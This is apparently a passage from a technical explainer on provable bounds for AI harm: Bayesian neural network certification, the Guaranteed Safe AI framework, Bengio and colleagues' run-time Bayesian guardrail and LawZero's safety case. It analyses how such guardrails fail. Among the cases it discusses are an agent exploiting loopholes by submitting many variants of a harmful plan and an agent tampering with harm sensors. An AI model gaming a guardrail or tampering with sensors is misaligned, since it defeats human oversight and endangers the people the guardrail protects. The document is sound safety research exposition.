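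(average prediction − true value)² + variance = 0.0784 + 0.00004.

Disagreement among the networks reflects only the second part, which is about a two-thousandth of the total. A sixth network would probably also give a value near 0.02, which would show that the training program is consistent but give no information about the error.

### Certifying whole boxes of weights

Sampling can contribute to a sound bound if the draws are used only to decide where to look for a proof. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) use it this way in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* to bound the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every permitted input. They fix the posterior but assume nothing about how the input is chosen from the permitted set, so an attacker may even choose it after seeing the weights. One minus the probability of safety is therefore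 the upper probability of harm.

The method has four steps:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put a box around it by giving each weight a range.
2. Compute limits on the output that hold for every combination of weights in the box and every permitted input. If all these outputs are safe, keep the box.
3. Repeat, and merge boxes that overlap.
4. Add up the posterior probability, or mass, of the boxes, and count everything outside them as unsafe.

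An example from Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, is small enough to check by hand. A network has two weights, v and w, and a single permitted input, 1. Its output is

max(0, w × max(0, v)),

and it is safe if it is at most 1. Suppose v and w have independent standard normal distributions. Harm then requires both weights to be positive with a product above 1, which has a probability of 5.2%. An analyst who can't compute this might certify five boxes that don't overlap:

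| Range of v | Range of w | Highest output | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 0 | −3 to 3 | 0 | 0.497 |
| 0 to 1 | −3 to 1 | 1 | 0.287 |
| 1 to 3 | −3 to 0 | 0 | 0.078 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.026 |

The masses add up to 0.914, so the probability of harm is at most 8.6%. If she had found only the first three boxes, the bound would have been about 14%. Missing a box loosens the bound but never makes it false, because any weights outside the boxes she found are counted as harmful. Wicker and colleagues prove that the bound holds however the user picks the boxes.

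With an ensemble, overlooked networks make the result too low. If the analyst drew five networks from this posterior and checked only those, there would be a 76% chance that all five were safe, in which case she would report a maximum of 0.

Adding up the masses is valid only if the boxes don't overlap. Suppose she certifies the first box in the table and another in which both weights range from −1 to 1. Their masses are 0.497 and 0.466, and adding them would give an upper bound of 3.7% on the probability of harm, which is below the true 5.2%. Subtracting the overlap's mass of 0.233 from the sum gives a valid bound of about 27%. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) uses a Bonferroni bound to make this kind of correction.

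They also certify unsafe boxes, which gives a lower bound on the probability of harm. In the example, every network with both weights above 1 and at most 3 is unsafe. This box has a mass of 0.0247, so the probability of harm is between 2.4% and 8.6%. If the limit were 5%, these bounds wouldn't show whether the probability exceeds it.

Because the posterior is a single known distribution, sampling alone can also give a statistical bound. If an exact verifier finds that all 500 sampled networks are safe, the analyst can be 95% confident that the probability of harm is at most 0.6%. Wicker and colleagues want a bound with no chance of error, and they argue that statistical bounds may not be enough for safety-critical uses.

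### Bounds for larger networks

In 2020 Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a network with 512 hidden neurons that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. The first two properties require it to advise a descent or a climb throughout certain regions of the input space, and the other two forbid this advice in another region. They used two ways of bounding the output. The first passes an interval through each layer. The second uses straight lines, like those for the small classifier in the last section. In terms of harm, the bounds are:

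| Property | Intervals | Time | Straight lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advises a descent | 2.61% | 136 s | 2.02% | 723 s |
| Always advises a climb | 2.99% | 117 s | 1.33% | 628 s |
| Never advises a descent | 0.01% | 26 s | 0.01% | 139 s |
| Never advises a climb | 0.01% | 26 s | 0.01% | 148 s |

For handwritten digits, the certified probability of safety for a network with two layers of 512 neurons was within 5% of an estimate from 500 posterior draws. The network has nearly a million parameters, but the test allowed each pixel to change by only 0.001.

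Large networks are difficult because they have so many weights. If the box extends two standard deviations on either side of the mean for each of 100 independent weights, it contains any one weight with a probability of 95%, but all of them with a probability of only about 1%. With a million such weights, a box that extends five standard deviations on either side contains them all with a probability of just 56%. A useful box must therefore be very wide in every direction, and the network must be safe for every setting of the weights inside it.

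Batten and colleagues attribute the earlier method's weak bounds to its fixed-size boxes. Their boxes start small and grow until the safety check fails. In the example with two weights, a box around zero with a half-width of 0.5 has a mass of 0.147. At a half-width of 1, the box is still safe and its mass is 0.466. At 1.5 the check fails, so the algorithm keeps the previous box. A second version also uses the network's gradient to extend the box in directions that don't bring the output closer to the limit. On standard image tests, their bounds were up to 40% tighter.

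The 2023 method of Wicker and colleagues can also bound the averaged prediction, which is what most users of a Bayesian neural network act on. It multiplies the worst output in each box by the box's mass, assumes the worst possible output for the weights outside the boxes, and adds up the contributions. Suppose the boxes have a total mass of 0.9 and the predicted probability of harm never exceeds 0.02 inside them. The average is then at most 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118, of which 0.1 comes from the weights outside the boxes. For one photograph of a speed-limit sign, Wicker and colleagues proved that the average probability of the correct class is at least 0.81 when every colour value may change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

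These bounds hold for the posterior that the program uses, which is normally an approximation. The program can calculate the probability of each box exactly if that posterior is a normal distribution with independent weights. Some training methods instead produce a list of sampled weights. Wicker and colleagues then shrink each box to a single sample and give it that sample's probability. The resulting bounds hold for the list, but the list gives no probability to networks between the samples, so the bounds may not hold for the posterior that it approximates.

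Developers can also use certified boxes to change the system. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) finds a box around the weights' average values within which a controller stays safe indefinitely, and proposes rejecting any draw outside it. In the example with two weights, a program that redraws until the weights fall in one of the five boxes would never cause harm.

The same idea can cover networks that have not been trained. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts with ranges for the weights. These ranges contain every network the training procedure would produce if up to k training examples changed. Passing them through the network gives sound limits on the error for any test input.

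### When the input distribution is uncertain

The box methods assume nothing about how likely each permitted input is. Analysts often know a little about these likelihoods, and a verifier can use that knowledge to bound the probability of harm over a set of input distributions.

Suppose a small network with one input x computes

y = 2 × max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2),

and an output above 3.5 is harmful. The analyst knows that x lies between 0 and 1 with probability 0.90, between 1 and 3 with probability 0.08, and between 3 and 5 with probability 0.02. She knows nothing about how x is distributed within each range. If she assumed a uniform distribution in each, the probability of harm would be 0.015, but that is an inner estimate from one member of her credal set.

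To get an outer bound, she encloses the output for each range and adds up the probabilities of the ranges that might cause harm. In the first range, the output is always 0. In the second, the first term is at most 4 and the second term may be as low as 0, so the output may be as high as 4. In the third, x = 5 gives an output of 5, which is harmful. Adding the probabilities of the second and third ranges gives a bound of 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.

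The limit of 4 is too high, and splitting the range corrects it, as it did for the small classifier. With cuts at 2 and 2.5, the highest possible outputs in the three parts are 2, 3 and 3.5, so none of the parts can produce a harmful output. She doesn't need to know how the probability of 0.08 is divided among the parts. The bound falls to 0.02, and a distribution that puts all the probability of the third range on x = 5 attains it.

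She can combine this with boxes of weights. Suppose the boxes have a mass of 0.97, the chosen input ranges have a probability of 0.98, and a verifier has shown that every network in the boxes is safe for every input in the ranges. Harm then requires weights outside the boxes or an input outside the ranges, so its probability is at most 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. If she knows that the inputs are independent of the weights, the bound falls only slightly, to 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.0494.

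## Run-time harm checks in proposals for guaranteed safe AI

To verify a neural network, an analyst needs only the network and its permitted inputs. If an AI system orders chemicals or runs computer programs, the harm may happen far outside the network, so she also needs a model of how the world responds. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

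- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the system against the specification and issues a quantitative guarantee, which holds relative to the world model.

The world model may be a set of models, which then serves as a credal set. For example, it can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what the person will do, and the verifier must then establish safety for each possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to overestimate the possible effects where feasible, which is a relaxation.

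Such a guarantee is weaker if the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues would have a confidence of (1 − ε)^n in a proof about n steps. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that is about 37%.

### What counts as a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly systematic kinds of testing. The following table describes the rest and gives a rough equivalent from the earlier cases:

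| Level | What the verifier provides | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | An estimate that would converge if the verifier ran forever | Random draws for the accident chain |
| 7 | The same, with a search that starts where failures seem likely | Random draws combined with a gradient attack |
| 8 | Also a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run | Random draws with the sample-size formula |
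| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure | An unfinished branch-and-bound run |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check | The line X/5 for the damage example |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. But its definition of a guaranteed safe system is more lenient, because it also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee". The text before the definition allows an estimate of an upper bound that converges as computing resources grow, and a level 6 verifier can provide such an estimate. The abstract, by contrast, describes the verifier's product as "an auditable proof certificate".

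The difference matters because every real computation stops. Under the lenient reading, the analyst of the accident chain could call her system guaranteed safe after 1,000 draws, even though the largest value she had found was typically an eighth of the upper probability.

Level 8 is a borderline case. If the formula gives an upper limit on the probability of everything the verifier has not covered, she can treat all the uncovered cases as harmful and obtain a sound bound, as with the boxes of weights for Bayesian neural networks. If it measures only a share of the possible states or of a sampling distribution, all the harm may lie in the remainder. The 0.46% for the accident chain was such a share.

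### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a verifier for this framework that runs while the AI system is in use. Nobody can check every possible situation in advance, so this guardrail checks each action the system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm may be too high.

Several theories of the world may fit the data but predict different probabilities of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts can't be an underestimate, but a committee that included every conceivable theory would nearly always have a member that predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore include only theories that are plausible given the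 data.

They measure plausibility by the posterior, which is proportional to a theory's prior probability times the probability it gave to the observed data. They rank the theories by posterior and keep a theory if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. An invented example with four theories shows how this works:

| Theory | Posterior | Fraction of the running total | Probability of harm |
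|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With α = 0.1, the set contains A and B, and the highest probability of harm is 0.02. With α = 0.05, it also contains C, and the highest probability is 0.20. With α = 0.01, it contains all four theories, and the highest probability is 0.90. The posterior-weighted average probability of harm over the theories is 0.046. An analyst who tolerates a probability of 0.1 would allow the action using either the average or the highest probability in the smallest set.

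Proposition 4.5 of the paper determines how small α has to be. It assumes that the theories form a finite or countable list, that the true theory is on it with a positive prior probability P, and that

α < δ × P.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the maximum over the plausible set in any context. If the four theories have equal priors of 0.25 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.0125. Of the three sets above, only the one with all four theories uses an α that small, so the bound is 0.90.

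The proof uses the fact that when the data come from the true theory, the expected value of 1 divided by that theory's posterior never rises as more data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a stock that nobody expects to rise. The chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, since buyers could otherwise expect a profit. Likewise, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × P is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it also stays above α. Any theory with a posterior of at least α belongs to the set, because the running total never exceeds 1.

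The argument doesn't require independent observations, which matters for an agent because its actions influence what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent observations. The analyst multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and picks the theory with the largest product, which is D in the example. With enough data, that theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The guarantee is asymptotic, since the theorem gives no bound on how much data is needed.

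The condition on α is hard to check because the analyst must know a lower limit on the prior probability of a theory she hasn't identified. A common prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit in its description. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, α must be below about 4 × 10^−32 for δ = 0.05. If the list of theories is infinite, no value of α is small enough for all of them.

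Bengio and colleagues use sensor tampering to illustrate an advantage of a small α over an average. Under one theory, the harm variable shows whether harm has occurred, while under another it shows only whether the sensors have recorded harm. The data can't distinguish these theories until the recording fails, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change before then. If α is small enough, both theories remain in the set, and the guardrail can block even a first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the true theory.

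### A test with 1,024 theories

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a game they call an exploding bandit. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent chooses up to 25 times among ten actions. Each action has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An action's average reward is the number of its features that count, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the expected average reward of the best action, which works out to about 4.1.

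Each of the four guardrails compared in the experiment blocks an action if its estimate of the probability of an explosion exceeds a limit C. One uses the maximum over the plausible set, one uses the theory with the largest product, and one uses the posterior average. The fourth, a "cheating" guardrail, uses the true theory.

Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each action separately. If every action had a 10% chance of an explosion, 93% of full episodes would end in one. The posterior average had no explosions at small limits but frequent ones at larger limits, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

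Results for the plausible set depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. Values in between gave results similar to the posterior average. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as cautious as one based on a plausible set with a low α. Its theorem assumes independent data, but the data here were not independent.

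For δ = 0.05, an α that meets the condition must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. An α this small is so restrictive because it puts all 1,024 theories in the set before the first action, including one in which every feature adds to the reward. For an action with five features, that theory gives an average reward of 5 and an explosion probability of 81%, compared with 14% for the average over all the theories. At C = 0.1, the guardrail would allow only actions with at most two features. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten actions has so few, so the guardrail would block them all and the episode would end immediately.

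Bengio and colleagues also ran 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and compared the maximum over the plausible set with the true probability. For larger values of α, the maximum exceeded the true probability far more often than the theorem requires. However, the theorem's minimum rate is 1 − 1,024α, which is negative for any α above about 0.001, so it guarantees nothing at those values. For actions with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave a maximum below the true probability. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions, so judging the guardrail by that rate would miss its failures on the actions it was meant to stop.

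### Three ways for the computed maximum to be too low

Data can mislead, and with δ = 0.05 the theorem allows the true theory to drop out of the set in up to 5% of possible histories. The share of approvals that rest on a false bound can be higher. If a guardrail approves some action in only 10% of histories, and these include a full 5% in which the true theory has dropped out, half of the approvals rest on a false bound. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a rule that permits an action only if every causal graph still under consideration predicts a benefit. It notes that its theorem limits the probability of acting and doing harm together, not the probability of harm given action.

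An approximate posterior can also exclude the true theory. The relevant posteriors are so small that an approximation may look excellent and still omit them. In the bandit, an approximation that misplaces only 1% of the total probability could give no weight to 200 theories that each have a posterior of 0.00005.

Finally, the search may miss the most cautious theory. Even if the posterior is exact, a guardrail that examines only some of the plausible theories and keeps the largest probability of harm can underestimate the maximum, though it can't overestimate it. If it estimates each probability by simulation, noise can also push the result up or down. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone. The bandit doesn't test this difficulty, since a computer can easily check all 1,024 theories.

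### How many draws does it take to find an unlikely theory?

Suppose the analyst can draw theories from the exact posterior, and she takes the largest probability of harm among those she has drawn. In the bandit, a theory with a posterior of 0.05/1,024 ≈ 0.000049 may be the true one, and the guarantee has to cover it. The chance that it appears at least once in n draws is

1 − (1 − 0.000049)^n.

| Draws | Chance that the theory appears |
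|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 39% |
| about 61,000 | 95% |

If this theory gives an action a 90% probability of harm and every other theory gives 0.1%, a guardrail that relies on 1,000 draws will report 0.1% about 95 times in 100.

Checking the 1,024 theories one by one would take far less work than sampling. With a uniform prior and δ = 0.05, sampling needs about 60 times as many draws as there are theories, however many there are. If the hidden list had 30 entries instead of ten, there would be about a billion theories, and sampling would need about 64 billion draws.

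With enough exact draws, though, she can get a statistical guarantee. She doesn't need to find the most cautious theory, only the true one or another at least as cautious. The true theory's posterior is at least 0.000049 with probability 95%, and 61,000 draws would then miss it at most 5% of the time. The chances of these two errors add up to at most 10%, so at any one step the largest value found is an upper bound with 90% confidence. The accident chain had no comparable guarantee, because no theorem set a minimum weight for the worst case in the sampling distribution.

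Each new decision requires new draws. To keep the chance of missing the true theory at 5% over all 25 steps of an episode, the analyst needs about 127,000 draws per step. The calculation assumes exact draws from the posterior, which the analyst is unlikely to have for theories of the real world.

### Which remedies restore a bound?

Bengio and colleagues end with six open problems, several of which concern these errors. To estimate the posterior, they suggest amortized inference, in which a neural network is trained in advance so that it can answer quickly at run time. They also mention improved Monte Carlo methods. For the search, they again suggest amortized inference, combined with sampling at a low or gradually falling "temperature", which concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring theories. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the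 aim as a search for "cautious but plausible hypotheses".

These methods may find dangerous theories that ordinary sampling would miss, which would let the guardrail block more harmful actions. But they only improve the inner estimate. A trained network may propose no dangerous theory because none exists or because the network failed to find one. Sampling methods with a convergence theorem reach level 6, but the theorem doesn't bound the error when the guardrail has to decide.

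Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's errors, and how to make sure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. Loopholes can make a small error rate much more serious. If the guardrail has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each variant of a harmful plan, independently of the others, an agent that submits 100 variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

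A sound bound requires a proven limit on what the computation has left out. The analyst could list theories and add up their posteriors. Once the list holds more than 1 − α of the total, no missing theory can have a posterior of α or more. The true theory is then on the list with probability at least 1 − δ, and the list's maximum is a valid bound. In the bandit, a list with 99.99% of the posterior would not be enough, because the remaining 0.01% could belong to two plausible theories. To know what share her list holds, the analyst also needs a proven limit on the total weight of the theories she hasn't visited.

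A similar correction works for an approximate posterior. If there is a proof that no estimate is more than ten times too low, the set can include every theory whose estimated posterior is at least α/10, and it will still contain the true theory whenever the original theorem guarantees it. If the factor of ten is only the largest error observed in tests, the true theory's error may be larger, and the set may then exclude it.

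Bengio and colleagues also make a suggestion that could lead to a sound bound. Since complete theories may be too large to handle, they propose working with partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what might go wrong. If the analyst can derive an upper limit that holds for every theory consistent with a partial explanation, she can use that limit in branch and bound. In the bandit, she might fix five entries of the hidden list and leave five open. She can then assume that all the open features pay, which gives an upper limit on the probability of an explosion for 32 theories in one calculation. She can ignore this group only if she proves that each of the 32 has a posterior below α. A partial explanation that merely describes one plausible way for things to go wrong would not give such a limit.

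One proposed remedy for excessive caution is to have the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior. The demonstrations can rule out some theories that predict harm, which shrinks the set of plausible theories. This can make a sound guardrail more useful, but it doesn't correct errors in the posterior or the search.

### LawZero's guardrail

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also from 2025, builds a larger proposal on the same Bayesian foundation. It describes a "Scientist AI" that would use the posterior over theories to predict and explain events.

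In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, released a formal safety case for this design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper's acknowledgments include support from ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when he and his colleagues proposed the framework.

The new guardrail uses a trained predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. Each estimate approximates the posterior average, and the guardrail doesn't search for the most cautious theory. It converts both estimates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set limit or more. In the example with four theories, the average probability of harm from releasing the answer is 0.046. If the probability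 of harm without the answer is 0.01 under every theory, releasing it raises the log-odds by 1.6. Under theory D alone, the rise is 6.8. With a limit of 2, the guardrail would release the answer even though theory D is in the plausible set and gives a 90% probability of harm.

This avoids much of the overcaution seen in the bandit, and an analyst who trusts the prior can reasonably base a decision on the average. But the average is not an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory. Bengio and colleagues state that their safety claims are relative to the Bayesian posterior, not to the truth.

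Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin for the predictor's own errors. For example, if the estimate is never off by more than 0.01, an estimate below 0.04 shows that the exact posterior probability is below 0.05. A proven error limit would make this a sound bound on the posterior average. They instead assume that the errors shrink as training continues, and leave corrections for finite computing outside the paper's scope. As future work, they suggest an explicit estimator of the error, so that the threshold can adapt near safety-critical decisions. An accurate estimator would help, but an estimated error can be too low, as can a Lipschitz constant estimated from samples.

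Their main theorem concerns the training process. A predictor is dangerous if the system, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, and prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C limits how much training can multiply the share in any band. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%. The inequality is sound, but neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Because R covers every band, testing some predictors gives only an inner estimate of it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a search can refute the claim that R is small if it finds many dangerous predictors,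 but cannot certify the claim if it finds none.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail must wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. This is the same problem as a common cause in the accident chain, but on a far larger scale. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors that matter for harm hardly affect the training loss.

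Readers who doubt the assumption about C can rely on a simpler result, also asymptotic, in which the risk approaches that of a guardrail with the exact posterior as training continues without limit. It also requires that the exact posterior's guardrail keep the total risk within the limit over a whole deployment. Limiting the risk of each answer doesn't ensure this, because many small risks can add up, as they did for the cheating guardrail in the bandit. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the release, describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".
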